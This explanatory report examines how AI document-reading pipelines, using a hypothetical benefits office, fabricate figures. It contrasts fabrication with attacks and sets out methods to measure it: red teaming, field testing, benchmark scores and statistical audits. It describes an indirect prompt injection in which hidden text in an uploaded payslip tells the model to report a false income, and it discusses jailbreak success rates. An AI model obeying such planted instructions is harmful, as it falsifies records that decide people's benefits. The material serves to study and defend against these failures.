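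Churilov reported the shared names privately on 29 April 2026, and the list was made public by mistake the next day. Security researchers normally keep a flaw secret until there is a fix, to avoid helping attackers. Here, publication had no visible effect, since someone registered about 1% of the published names and about 1% of the unpublished ones. However, the comparison was too small to detect anything but a large increase. Churilov now avoids printing names that an outsider could register.

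Churilov also had trouble finding someone to report the problem to. PyPI had a security contact, but npm's security mailbox no longer accepted outside reports, and its support site redirected researchers to a bug bounty that was unsuitable for academic findings. No single organisation can fix the whole problem, because the fault arises in several companies' models while the danger arises in a registry that someone else runs.

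On balance, invented packages belong with the security team. The model fabricates the package name on its own, but serious harm usually requires an attacker. A made-up income is different because it harms the applicant directly and produces no error message.

### False output caused by planted text

An attacker can also cause the false output through indirect prompt injection, which means placing instructions in material the model will read later, such as a web page or an uploaded document. An applicant to the benefits office might submit a file containing a hidden instruction to report a low income. The resulting record would look the same as one produced by a forgery or a fabrication.

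| What the file contains | What the model returns | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A forged payslip for 900 dollars | 900 | The document is false, and the model read it correctly |
| A real payslip for 2,600 dollars and hidden text telling the model to report 900 | 900 | An attacker controlled the output |
| A blank page | 900 | The model made up the figure |

The hidden-text case is better treated as an attack, even though it meets the definition of fabrication if an instruction doesn't count as a source, since no document supports an income of 900. Google's 2023 rules similarly excluded hallucinations in a user's own session but included prompt injection into tools whose output is used for decisions that directly affect "victim users". An employer planting text that raised an applicant's recorded income would fit that description well. An applicant planting text in their own file is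 harder to classify, because the victim is the office.

Prompt injection has no complete fix either. Programmers can protect a database by sending commands and data separately, so the database never runs data as a command, but a language model receives both as one stream of text. As a result, Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told ReversingLabs, "every mitigation lowers probability without reaching zero." OpenAI's 50% threshold also allows for attacks that work only some of the time. Of the six points in the comparison, the presence of an adversary is therefore the most reliable way to tell which kind of failure an office is facing.

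Attackers can learn from what works. An applicant who finds effective wording can share it with many others, and they can change it when the office starts blocking it. This makes the office's past rate of attacks a poor predictor of next month's rate. No one is altering blank pages to get around the office's defenses, so the past rate of fabrication is a better predictor, provided that the model, the software and the mix of documents stay the same.

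### One reporting process or two

Steve Wilson, who founded OWASP's list, treats the two problems together. In OWASP's (2026) announcement, he says security must rest on the assumption that "AI will sometimes fail or be fooled" and on enforceable controls over what systems can access, decide and do. The hidden-text case supports at least a shared process for reporting both problems. A clerk who notices an income of 900 beside a payslip for 2,600 can't know whether the cause is an attack or a fabrication, and shouldn't have to choose between two reporting forms.

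OpenAI may transfer a report between its safety and security programmes, depending on which team is responsible. SecurityWeek reports that Google now has a single panel for both abuse and security reports, which pays whichever reward is higher. Neither arrangement covers ordinary fabrications, which still go to product feedback.

Handling both the same way after the report arrives would be riskier. A security team is used to reproducing a flaw, fixing it and closing the case. If the team reruns a file and the model returns the correct income this time, it may close a report of a real fabrication as unconfirmed. The benefits office could collect all reports in one place and keep the original file with each. An investigator could then run the file several times with any hidden text and several times without it. If the income is 900 only when the text is present, the security team should look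 for the same text in other applications. If there is no hidden text, or removing it makes no difference, the pipeline's maintainers should look for other files with the same missing page.

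## What red teaming and security testing can and cannot show

Red teaming is testing in which people or programs try to make a system fail. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to the Prussian army's war games of the early nineteenth century, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. The US National Security Agency used red teams to test classified computer systems in the 1980s, and AI companies now use them to test models and products.

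Microsoft's red team had tested more than 100 generative AI products by October 2024. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes each exercise in terms of five parts.

| Part | Meaning | Example in the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| System | The model or application under test | The upload page, the model and the income rule together |
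| Actor | The person whom the testers imitate | An applicant with a faulty phone camera |
| Procedure | The steps that reproduce the failure | Upload a blank photo and wait for the decision |
| Weakness | Whatever makes the failure possible | The income field has no value for "missing" |
| Impact | The harm that follows | The office wrongly refuses the applicant |

A red team starts from a possible impact and works backwards to the ways someone could cause it, whether or not that person means harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful output is probably worse when an ordinary user triggers it by accident than when an attacker extracts it. Red teaming can therefore cover fabrication, which can happen without an attacker. The team reports what it finds, and the product's developers are responsible for the fixes.

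Penetration testing is narrower. The tester looks for a way into a system, or to data and permissions that an outsider should not have. In one of Microsoft's cases, which was close to a penetration test, the team scanned a video-processing application, found an outdated component, and showed that a specially made video file could give an attacker access to internal resources. The developers updated the component and isolated it from the network. A penetration test of the benefits office could find the flaw that exposes other people's payslips. Even if it found nothing, it would not show whether any incomes were made up, because the tester never compares an income with a payslip.

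### Existence and frequency

When a red teamer uploads a blank page and the model returns 2,150, the team has shown that the pipeline can fabricate an income. A bug bounty report has the same value and the same limit. The number of applicants affected also depends on how often the trigger occurs in ordinary use:

fabrications = applications × share with the trigger × fabrication rate when the trigger is present

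Suppose the model makes up an income for 60% of blank pages. This fault causes 150 fabrications a month if one application in 200 contains only a blank page, but three if the share is one in 10,000. The red team would report the same result in both cases.

The overall success rate of an exercise is even less informative, because testers choose cases they expect the pipeline to get wrong. If 60 of their 200 files produce a fabrication, the 30% rate reflects the testers' skill as well as the pipeline's quality, and a better team would get a higher rate from the same pipeline.

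Repeating a test shows how a model responds to a prompt, but not how often customers write similar ones. To look for gender bias in an image generator, Microsoft's team sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that when they find a prompt that produces harmful output, they may not know why it did or how likely it is to do so again.

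One of their eight lessons is that "AI red teaming is not safety benchmarking". A benchmark makes models easy to compare because it gives them all the same questions, but it covers only the kinds of harm its designers anticipated. Red teaming takes more human effort but can discover new kinds. Neither measures the fabrication rate on the benefits office's own files, because neither tests a random sample of them.

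### The rule of three

To support a claim about frequency, the office needs a random sample of ordinary applications and someone to compare each extracted income with the documents. Suppose it checks n cases and finds no fabrications. The true rate could still be above zero. If the rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance that all n are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

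(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which drug researchers use when they see no cases of a side effect in a trial. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, a sample of size n would contain at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

| Clean random cases | Upper bound on the rate | Fabrications the bound still allows in the office |
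|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 500 a month |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 a month |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5 a month |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or one in 100,000 | 1 every two months |

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates the exact number of files as 2,995 for a rate of 0.1% and 299,572 for one in 100,000. If a clerk needs five minutes per file, checking 3,000 files takes 250 hours. Checking 300,000 would take 25,000 hours and use up six months of applications, so the office can't realistically support a claim of one in 100,000 this way.

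The rule also assumes the checker notices every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were before relying on a count of zero. If the clerk notices only 80% of fabrications, the bound rises to 3/(0.8n), and the office needs 3,750 clean cases to support a rate below 0.1%.

A test that finds no failures can still be strong evidence against a common failure. Kaur's example is AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. A model with a 1% failure rate would have only a 0.5% chance of passing all 520 independent tests, but a model with a 0.1% failure rate would have a 59% chance. Kaur concludes that existing benchmarks are adequate for common harms but far too small for rare ones, though the harm rates in the analysis are assumptions.

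Kaur also calculates that a clean run of 520 carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a run with one failure when distinguishing a 1% failure rate from a 0.5% rate. At a 1% rate, a run of 520 would have about five failures on average, so a single failure also favours the lower rate.

### Which cases count

The rule of three requires cases drawn at random from the population the claim is about. Suppose a red team tries 3,000 difficult files and the pipeline handles them all correctly. This would be stronger evidence than a clean run on 3,000 ordinary files if every ordinary file were easier than the ones the team tried. But the team may have spent all its time on forged payslips and never tried a payslip that conflicts with a bank statement. As Kaur points out, a clean test on one set of inputs puts no limit on the failure rate for another set unless some assumption links the two. Kaur compared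 prompts from AdvBench and a second benchmark against 9,089 real chatbot queries, and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries.

Red-team cases also depend on one another. If a tester makes a hundred attempts, each based on the result of the last, Kaur would count them as one trial.

A single red-team trial can be informative about whether a fault exists. Suppose, using Kaur's illustrative rates, that a team would succeed against 90% of systems that have a serious fault and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails, the odds that the system has the fault fall to a ninth of what they were, because (1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.1) = 1/9. To estimate the first rate, the office could give the team a pipeline with a known fault and see whether they find it. Kaur says laboratories often build such reference models but almost never report how often their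 testers succeed against them.

Ordinary cases can also count for less than their number suggests. If the office picks 300 employers and takes ten payslips from each, payslips from the same employer will tend to succeed or fail together. A common approximation for the effective sample size is

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of cases per group and ρ is the correlation within a group. With a correlation of 0.1, the 3,000 payslips are worth about 1,580 independent ones, and the upper bound is nearly 0.2% instead of 0.1%.

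The count has to restart after a model update, because the earlier cases were run on the old model. A clean record with GPT-5.1, for example, would have been a poor guide to GPT-5.2, which did much worse in the missing-image tests. The office can rerun its stored files through the new model and compare the results with the incomes it has already verified, so it doesn't have to repeat all the work. But if the developers have adjusted the prompt to fix errors the model made on those files, the files no longer give an unbiased test.

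A new kind of applicant also needs a separate count of clean cases. Suppose the office starts accepting more self-employed people, who upload invoices instead of payslips. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug safety, explains that the rule of three also applies to subgroups. If only 30 of the 3,000 clean cases came from self-employed people, the upper bound for them is 3/30, or 10%, and if none did, there is no bound for them.

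Separate bounds for many groups require more cases, because each bound has its own chance of being wrong. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) addresses the related problem of bounding the rates of many unseen kinds of event at once. A simple correction for 20 groups divides the 5% chance of error by 20. The bound for each group is then about 6/n, so the office needs twice as many cases per group to get the same bound.

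Testing each step of a task separately is not enough to show how likely an AI agent is to complete the whole task, even if the agent fails every test. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem for dangerous tasks with several steps. If a task has four steps and the agent fails all ten attempts at each, the results support a completion risk of at most 1% over 169 attempts when every failure sends the agent back to the start, but over only 10 attempts when the agent keeps its progress. Both figures assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed at a step in real use than in the test, which the test doesn't check.

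### Comparing attack success rates

Red-team reports often include an attack success rate, the share of attacks that a judge counts as successful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many comparisons of these rates are meaningless. Two rates are comparable if both are accurate estimates of quantities that make sense to compare.

Jailbreaks are techniques for getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse. In a study by Huang and colleagues, a new jailbreak succeeded on 89% of requests and an older one on 31%. But the new method generated 392 responses to each request and submitted the most promising one to the judge, while the old method generated only one. If a request has a 1% chance of success per attempt, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 attempts will succeed.

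Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how well repeated sampling alone would work. They took 160 requests from another study, applied no jailbreak, and sampled 50 responses to each from Llama 2 7B at a setting that made its output more random. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in the original study had reached 88%, although the two studies did not use identical judges.

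The same thing can happen in a test for fabrication. If the model has a 1% chance of making up an income each time it reads a file, a tester who runs every file 50 times will see at least one fabrication in about 40% of files. The benefits office runs each file once, so the relevant rate is 1%.

Errors by the judge can distort the rate further. In the terms used for the office's check,

reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

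Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both fail 50% of the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The reported failure rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge makes different kinds of error on the two systems. When failures are rare, most flags are false alarms. The office's check, which raises 2,875 flags a month, would make a true fabrication rate of 1% look like 5.75%.

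Chouldechova and colleagues criticize treating red teaming's success rate as a measurement, but they do not object to using red teaming as an "existence proof" that reveals problems nobody had thought of.

### Field testing

Majumdar and colleagues instead criticize AI red teams for concentrating on flaws in models and neglecting the systems around them. They want red teaming to begin before anyone builds the system, by asking whether the problem needs AI, and to continue until the system is retired. In the benefits office, a wider exercise could reveal that the upload software drops pages, which tests of the model alone would miss.

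They also recommend combining red teaming with other testing and continued monitoring, since systems and users change. Their paper is an argument rather than an experiment, so it doesn't measure how much more a wider exercise would find. A wider exercise would still produce a list of possible failures without showing how often they occur.

Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reality Check* for measuring ordinary use. In their account, red teaming identifies failures, and field testing determines how widespread those failures are in regular use. In a field test, hundreds or thousands of people use the system for everyday purposes under partly controlled conditions, over several days or weeks, while researchers record its output and what people do with it. The researchers also need random assignment, protections for participants, and an environment in which mistakes do no harm,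 so field testing is slower and more expensive than running a benchmark.

The benefits office could ask volunteers to photograph their payslips with their own phones. Some pictures would be blurred or cropped in ways no tester had thought of. Clerks could review the results for several weeks, which would show whether they check less carefully as they get used to the system. The main assumption is that volunteers resemble real applicants. People who struggle with forms may be less likely to volunteer, and their uploads may be the most likely to go wrong. The rule of three applies here too, so a test with 1,000 volunteers and no fabrications only supports a rate below 0.3%.

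Amironesei, Godil and colleagues tried both red teaming and field testing in a pilot at NIST, for which five organisations submitted seven applications. In the travel scenario, red teamers were told to make the application confidently give false information, such as a driving route from San Diego to Honolulu, while field testers only had to plan a trip. NIST (2025) published example scores for three applications, on a scale where 10 is the highest risk.

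| Type of test | Travel planner | TV guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |

A red-team score is not a reliable worst case. The TV guide, which was supposed to discuss programmes without revealing their plots, scored worse in ordinary use than under attack. That result depends on the testers' own opinions, which make up half of each score; the trained annotators rated the risk slightly higher in red teaming (3.75) than in field testing (3.58). The meal planner did worst on a fixed list of eight prompts about hamburgers and hot dogs. None of these scores is a failure rate, so they don't measure how often the travel planner misleads an ordinary traveller.

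### Rare triggers and forecasts

Red teaming can find rare failures that random sampling is likely to miss. Suppose a model always fabricates an income when it reads a certain payslip layout, which appears in one file in 20,000. A random sample of 3,000 files has only a 14% chance of including that layout, whereas a red teamer who suspects it can test it in minutes. The layout may also become common later, for example if a large employer adopts it.

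This reply depends on testers looking for triggers that real applicants will produce. Automated searches for failures do not remove the problem. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that these searches can find failures too rare to occur in practice and miss others because they look in the wrong place.

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, offer another way to avoid needing huge samples. They estimate each query's "elicitation probability", the chance that it produces a bad response, for example by running it many times. A query that looks safe in one run may fail once in a thousand, so a test with no visible failures can still provide information about risk.

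They then convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. For the riskiest queries, they expect a straight-line relationship:

ln(1/n) = a × ψ + b

Here 1/n is the share of queries with a score of at least ψ. The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. They can then use a test of 1,000 queries to forecast the score of the riskiest query in 100,000.

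Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They also forecast how many queries would exceed a given probability when very few or none had done so in the test, which is closer to what the benefits office needs. Those forecasts were off by a factor of about six or seven on average. If the office's forecast were five fabrications a month, the true number could easily be one or 30.

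The method assumes that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution, and that the trend seen in the test continues beyond the test's range. Jones and colleagues checked the method on query sets up to 1,000 times larger than the test set. They covered dangerous instructions and multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power, but not fabrication.

The straight line is plausible for scans that get gradually blurrier, because a sample of 1,000 will include some that are fairly hard to read. It is much less plausible for blank pages, which have a separate cause. If the test contains no blank pages, the scores on legible pages cannot be used to predict what the model does with a blank one.

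A red team can fill this gap by finding the trigger. The office can then use a program to count the blank pages in all 50,000 applications, without anyone checking an income, and use their share to calculate how many fabrications they cause. For triggers nobody has found, the office still has to audit a random sample of ordinary cases.

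## Measuring how often a pipeline fabricates

An audit of real cases takes weeks of clerks' time, so an office choosing a model will probably look at published benchmark scores first. The scores are useful for comparing models, but they don't give the fabrication rate of a particular pipeline.

### What the benchmarks count

Some benchmarks test what a model remembers. In *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), models answer 1,000 short factual questions without a search tool. Google selected these questions from OpenAI's SimpleQA and corrected them. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) use 6,000 harder questions from fields such as law, health and business, and tell each model to answer only if it is confident. For one question, models must give the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8, an answer of 25 counts as partly correct, and "I'm not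 certain" counts as no attempt.

These tests show what a model does when it lacks the answer, as happens in the benefits office whenever an upload fails. They can't show how well a model reads a payslip, because an applicant's income is not in any model's memory.

Other benchmarks supply a document and check whether it supports the answer. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) includes a grounding test that gives models documents of up to 32,000 tokens and asks for long answers based only on them. An answer fails if it contains even one unsupported claim. It also fails if it is too vague, because a model could otherwise score well by saying almost nothing.

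Summarisation leaderboards are simpler. Vectara, an AI company, has models summarise articles, then uses its own detection program to score each summary from 0 to 1. Anything below 0.5 counts as a hallucination, so the program's mistakes affect the published rate. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, by Vectara's researchers, cites the limitations of such detectors as the reason for developing a new judge, which draws on examples that people have labelled.

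In *HALC-Bench*, Dilmegani asks models for a figure that a long document does not contain. Of all these tests, this one is most like asking for an income when the payslip is missing.

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad et al., 2026) tests longer exchanges. A model answers a question about law, research, medicine or programming, then two follow-up questions, and has to cite a source for its factual claims. A claim fails if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. In programming, where citations are rare, a response fails if it uses a package or function that doesn't exist.

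The rate of unsupported claims can be very different from the rate of answers that contain one. If 2% of claims are unsupported and each answer contains 20 independent claims, about a third of the answers contain at least one unsupported claim (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%). *HalluHard* counts claims in three fields and whole responses in programming, so its overall average mixes the two rates. The model in the benefits office returns one income per file, so its two rates are the same.

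### How the choice of score changes the ranking

Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions from memory. All the scores below are invented.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 70 | 55 |
| Wrong answers | 25 | 10 |
| No answer | 5 | 35 |
| Accuracy when it answers | 74% | 85% |
| Hallucination rate | 83% | 22% |
| Net score | 45 | 45 |

The last two rows use the definitions of Jackson and colleagues. Their hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, including those it declined to answer. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

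Model A has the higher accuracy and model B gives fewer wrong answers, but their net scores are equal when each wrong answer loses one point. If each lost nine points, the penalty for a 90% confidence target, model A would score −155 and model B −35. A net score can also rank a model highly even if it never answers. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that declined every question would have scored 0 and come fourth of the 36 they tested.

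Real models also change rank depending on whether they are compared by correct answers or by wrong ones, as o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini did on SimpleQA. In Cheng and colleagues' memory test, OpenAI's o3 got slightly more questions right than GPT-5 (57.0% against 55.7%) but also got more wrong (about 41% against 31%).

### Scores of current models

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 revision, has the newest recall scores. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) gives March's leading score for grounding.

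| Test and date | Model and conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience v1.1, late 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, highest effort, no tools | 79% correct, net score 67 |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1, late 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon, medium effort, no tools | Hallucination rate of 4% |
| HALC-Bench, August 2026 | Claude Fable 5, working as an agent | 100% |
| HALC-Bench, August 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 98.1% |
| FACTS Grounding, March 2026 | GPT-5.2, with the document supplied | 76.2% |
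| HalluHard, February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, with web search | 30.2% hallucinated |
| HalluHard, February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, without web search | 60.0% hallucinated |

Recall has improved greatly. The best accuracy on AA-Omniscience was 39% in November 2025 and has since risen to 79%. That rise probably understates the progress, because the new version leaves out questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on it. Google DeepMind (2025) reported a similar trend on *SimpleQA Verified*, from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% for its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5 with web search reached 95.1% on the original SimpleQA, which is almost solved given that about 3% of the benchmark's own answers are wrong.

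It is less clear that the most accurate models have become better at declining to answer when they would be wrong. Fable 5.2's accuracy and net score imply that it answers about 12% of questions wrongly, more than half of the 21% it doesn't get right. Claude 4.1 Opus, which had the best net score in November 2025, answered 36% correctly and about 31% wrongly, roughly half of the 64% it didn't get right. The comparison is imperfect because the questions have changed, and those Fable still misses may be the most misleading. But Fable seems to give fewer wrong answers mainly because it can answer more questions correctly.

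Gemini 4 Carbon is much more cautious. Its hallucination rate is 4%, so it answers at most about 4% of all questions wrongly, a third of Fable's share. But a model doesn't need much knowledge to have a low rate. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest at 8%. For a step where documents are often missing, the hallucination rate is still more relevant than accuracy.

The HALC-Bench scores are encouraging for such a step, but the benchmark has only 204 questions. By the rule of three, even a perfect score would be consistent with a fabrication rate as high as about 1.5%, or 750 cases a month in the benefits office.

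Progress on grounding is harder to judge. Google DeepMind (2024) reported a top score of 83.6% on the first version of its test, but the company has since replaced the judges, so that score isn't comparable with later ones. On the current version, Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0%, below its predecessor's 74.2%, although it was far ahead on recall.

These scores are hard to interpret because the judges often make mistakes. Cheng and colleagues compared their two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, with human ratings of 320 answers. The percentages they report imply that human raters found unsupported content in 68 answers, and that Gemini caught 33 of these and GPT-5 caught 46. Gemini wrongly failed 42 of the other 252 answers, and GPT-5 wrongly failed 69. If the judges made errors at these rates on every model, a flawless model would score only about 78%, and GPT-5.2 would already be close to that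 maximum.

That assumption is doubtful. With the same error rates, a model that made an unsupported claim in every answer would score about 42%, yet o3 scored 36.2%. Failures for vagueness may explain some of the gap, or the judges may be harsher on some models than on others. A score of 76% therefore doesn't mean that GPT-5.2 fabricates something in 24% of its answers.

*HalluHard* found that, on research questions, web search reduced the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, and the share whose content the source did not support from 83.9% to 29.5%. With search, the model usually cited a real paper but often credited it with details it did not contain. Fan and colleagues point out that many papers were available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found. They tested models from 2025, and current ones may do better.

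The companies' own reports add only limited information. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company tests factual and input hallucinations separately, and that this model did better than earlier Claude models on nearly every measure of honesty. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) quotes a disclaimer from the GPT-6 Astra announcement: "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort." Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune that the model's system card does not always explain its evaluations properly.

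### Why a benchmark rate does not transfer

Benchmark designers choose questions that models get wrong, since an easy test can't separate one model from another. For their memory test, Cheng and colleagues kept only questions that five open models had all failed, so the error rates are high by design. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 models hallucinated at a rate of around 1% on LongFact, an older test of long answers about well-documented topics, while GPT-5 with reasoning averaged 64.8% on *HalluHard* without search. Neither figure predicts how often a model will invent an income when reading a photographed payslip.

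Benchmarks also differ from decision pipelines in the documents they use. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* finds a severe shortage of benchmarks with long source documents, partly because long documents are hard for people to label. A benefits file with a year of bank statements is the kind of material that is missing.

Prompts can change the result even when the questions stay the same. *SimpleQA Verified*, as run by the research organisation Epoch AI, originally gave models only the question. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. In August 2026 Epoch AI added an instruction that described the test as a guessing game with no penalty for errors, and the average rate of declining fell from 15% to under 1%. The instruction suits Epoch AI's aim of comparing models' factual recall, but the new scores can't show an office which model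 declines when it lacks an answer. The office's own prompt might also make a model decline more or less often.

The effort setting also affects how often a model hallucinates, but higher effort doesn't always lower the rate. On *HalluHard*'s legal questions, GPT-5.2 hallucinated 28.8% of the time at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. A pipeline usually runs at one setting, so a model's best score across settings may not apply to it. Scores can also change when the model stays the same. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported slightly higher scores on its general index of AI ability after it upgraded the models that grade the answers.

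Finally, benchmarks rarely weight errors by their consequences. One exception is Artificial Analysis's version of a legal test from the company Harvey, which gives no credit to work containing a material hallucination, even if it meets every other criterion. This is closer to how a benefits decision works, but a legal standard for material errors doesn't identify which income errors would put an applicant on the wrong side of the office's limit.

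### Auditing real cases

Before anyone looks at a file, the office should define the errors it will count. It should count all fabrications and, separately, those that change the decision, called decisive errors. The written rules should also cover awkward cases, such as a misread digit, which probably has to count as a fabrication because the labellers often can't tell it from an invented one.

Next, the office draws cases at random from everything the pipeline processed, including approvals, because a sample of appeals would miss nearly all the wrongful grants. The labellers should work from the applicant's original upload rather than the text that reached the model, so that they can see if the software dropped a page. If a payslip is missing, any income the model returned is a fabrication unless another document supports it, but the office has to contact the applicant or the employer to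 find out whether it changed the decision.

Random sampling finds few people from small groups. Suppose 5% of applicants are self-employed. A random sample of 2,000 would contain about 100 of them, and five fabrications in 100 would be consistent with any rate from about 2% to 11%. The office could instead sample 1,000 self-employed people and 1,000 others. Suppose it finds 48 fabrications among the self-employed and eight among the rest. Simply pooling them gives 56 in 2,000, or 2.8%, which is far too high because the self-employed make up half of the sample. Weighting each group by its real share of applicants corrects this:

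0.05 × 4.8% + 0.95 × 0.8% = 1.0%

The office now knows that the rate for self-employed people is about 3.6–6.3%. In exchange, the margin of error for the overall estimate rises from 0.44 to about 0.53 percentage points.

Two people should label every file independently, each writing down the income before seeing the model's figure. Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students label more than 120 claims from ten *HalluHard* answers, which took about ten hours. The students agreed on 92.5% of judgements about whether a source supported a claim. Such percentages can be misleading when errors are rare, because two clerks who each flagged 1% of files at random would still agree on about 98% of them.

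The overlap between the fabrications that two clerks find helps estimate how many both missed. Suppose one clerk finds 18 and the other 17, of which 15 are the same. Together they have found 20. If they miss cases independently, the estimated total is 18 × 17 / 15, or 20.4, so they have probably missed very few. That assumption fails if some fabrications are convincing enough to fool both clerks. A third person should settle the five cases that only one clerk flagged.

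Suppose the office takes a simple random sample of 2,000 files and ends up with 20 confirmed fabrications. The rate in the sample is 1.0%, but another sample might have contained 14 or 27. The Wilson interval gives a range for the true rate. If p is the rate in the sample, n the number of files and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

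For p = 0.01 and n = 2,000, this is

(0.01096 ± 0.00447) / 1.00192

or about 0.65% to 1.54%. In a month with 50,000 applications, the office should expect between 324 and 770 fabrications. The usual textbook interval, 1.0% plus or minus 0.44 points, is similar here. It fails for very small counts, since it shrinks to nothing when the sample contains no fabrications, whereas the Wilson interval still has an upper limit.

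The office should calculate a separate interval for decisive errors. If eight of the 20 fabrications changed the decision, the rate of decisive errors is 0.4%, with an interval of about 0.20% to 0.79%, or 101 to 394 wrong decisions a month. The relative uncertainty is larger than for all fabrications because the estimate is based on only eight cases.

If two clerks each spend five minutes on every file, 2,000 files take about 333 hours of work in total. Halving the width of the interval takes roughly four times as many files, and so roughly four times as much work.

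### Correcting an automated judge

A model can label all 50,000 files in place of the clerks, but its errors can make the share it flags differ from the true fabrication rate. If 1% of files contain fabrications, a model with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5% flags 5.75% of all files (0.80 × 1% + 0.05 × 99%).

Rogan and Gladen published a correction for imperfect tests in 1978. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains, it comes from solving the equation for the flagged share to obtain the true rate:

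true rate = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

For the benefits office, this gives

(0.0575 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.0075 / 0.75 = 1.0%

The correction is exact if the office knows both error rates. In practice, it has to estimate them from human-labelled files, and small mistakes matter a lot.

| Assumed false-alarm rate | Assumed sensitivity | Corrected fabrication rate |
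|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 1.0% |
| 4% | 80% | 2.3% |
| 6% | 80% | −0.3% |
| 5% | 70% | 1.2% |
| 5% | 90% | 0.9% |

Because most flags are false alarms, the corrected fabrication rate depends on a small difference between two similar numbers. An error of one percentage point in the false-alarm rate can therefore more than double the estimate or produce an impossible negative rate. An error of ten points in sensitivity hardly changes the estimate.

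Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to include this uncertainty in the interval. Let r be the flagged share of n files and θ the corrected rate. People have labelled m₀ correct incomes, which give the false-alarm rate f, and m₁ fabricated ones, which give the sensitivity s. Apart from some adjustments for small samples, the standard error is

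√[r(1 − r)/n + (1 − θ)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)

Suppose the judge has read all 50,000 files, and the office has tested it on 1,000 correct incomes and 100 fabricated ones. The standard error of the estimated fabrication rate is about 0.92 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from zero to about 2.8%, or up to 1,400 fabrications a month. This is much less precise than having clerks label 2,000 files and ignoring the judge. About 97% of the variance comes from uncertainty in the judge's false-alarm rate. To match the clerks' precision, the office would need to test the judge on roughly 30,000 correct incomes, and checking that many would leave little need for the judge.

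Automated judges are more useful when errors are common or the judge is very accurate. Lee and colleagues work out when their method beats labelling by people alone. They also propose testing the judge on a small pilot set, then using the results to decide how many correct and how many incorrect cases to label. The benefits office should put most of its labelling effort into correct incomes. It might still struggle to find 100 fabricated ones, since that would take a random sample of about 10,000 files. It could insert false incomes, but these may be easier to spot than the model's fabrications, which would make the judge's sensitivity look too high.

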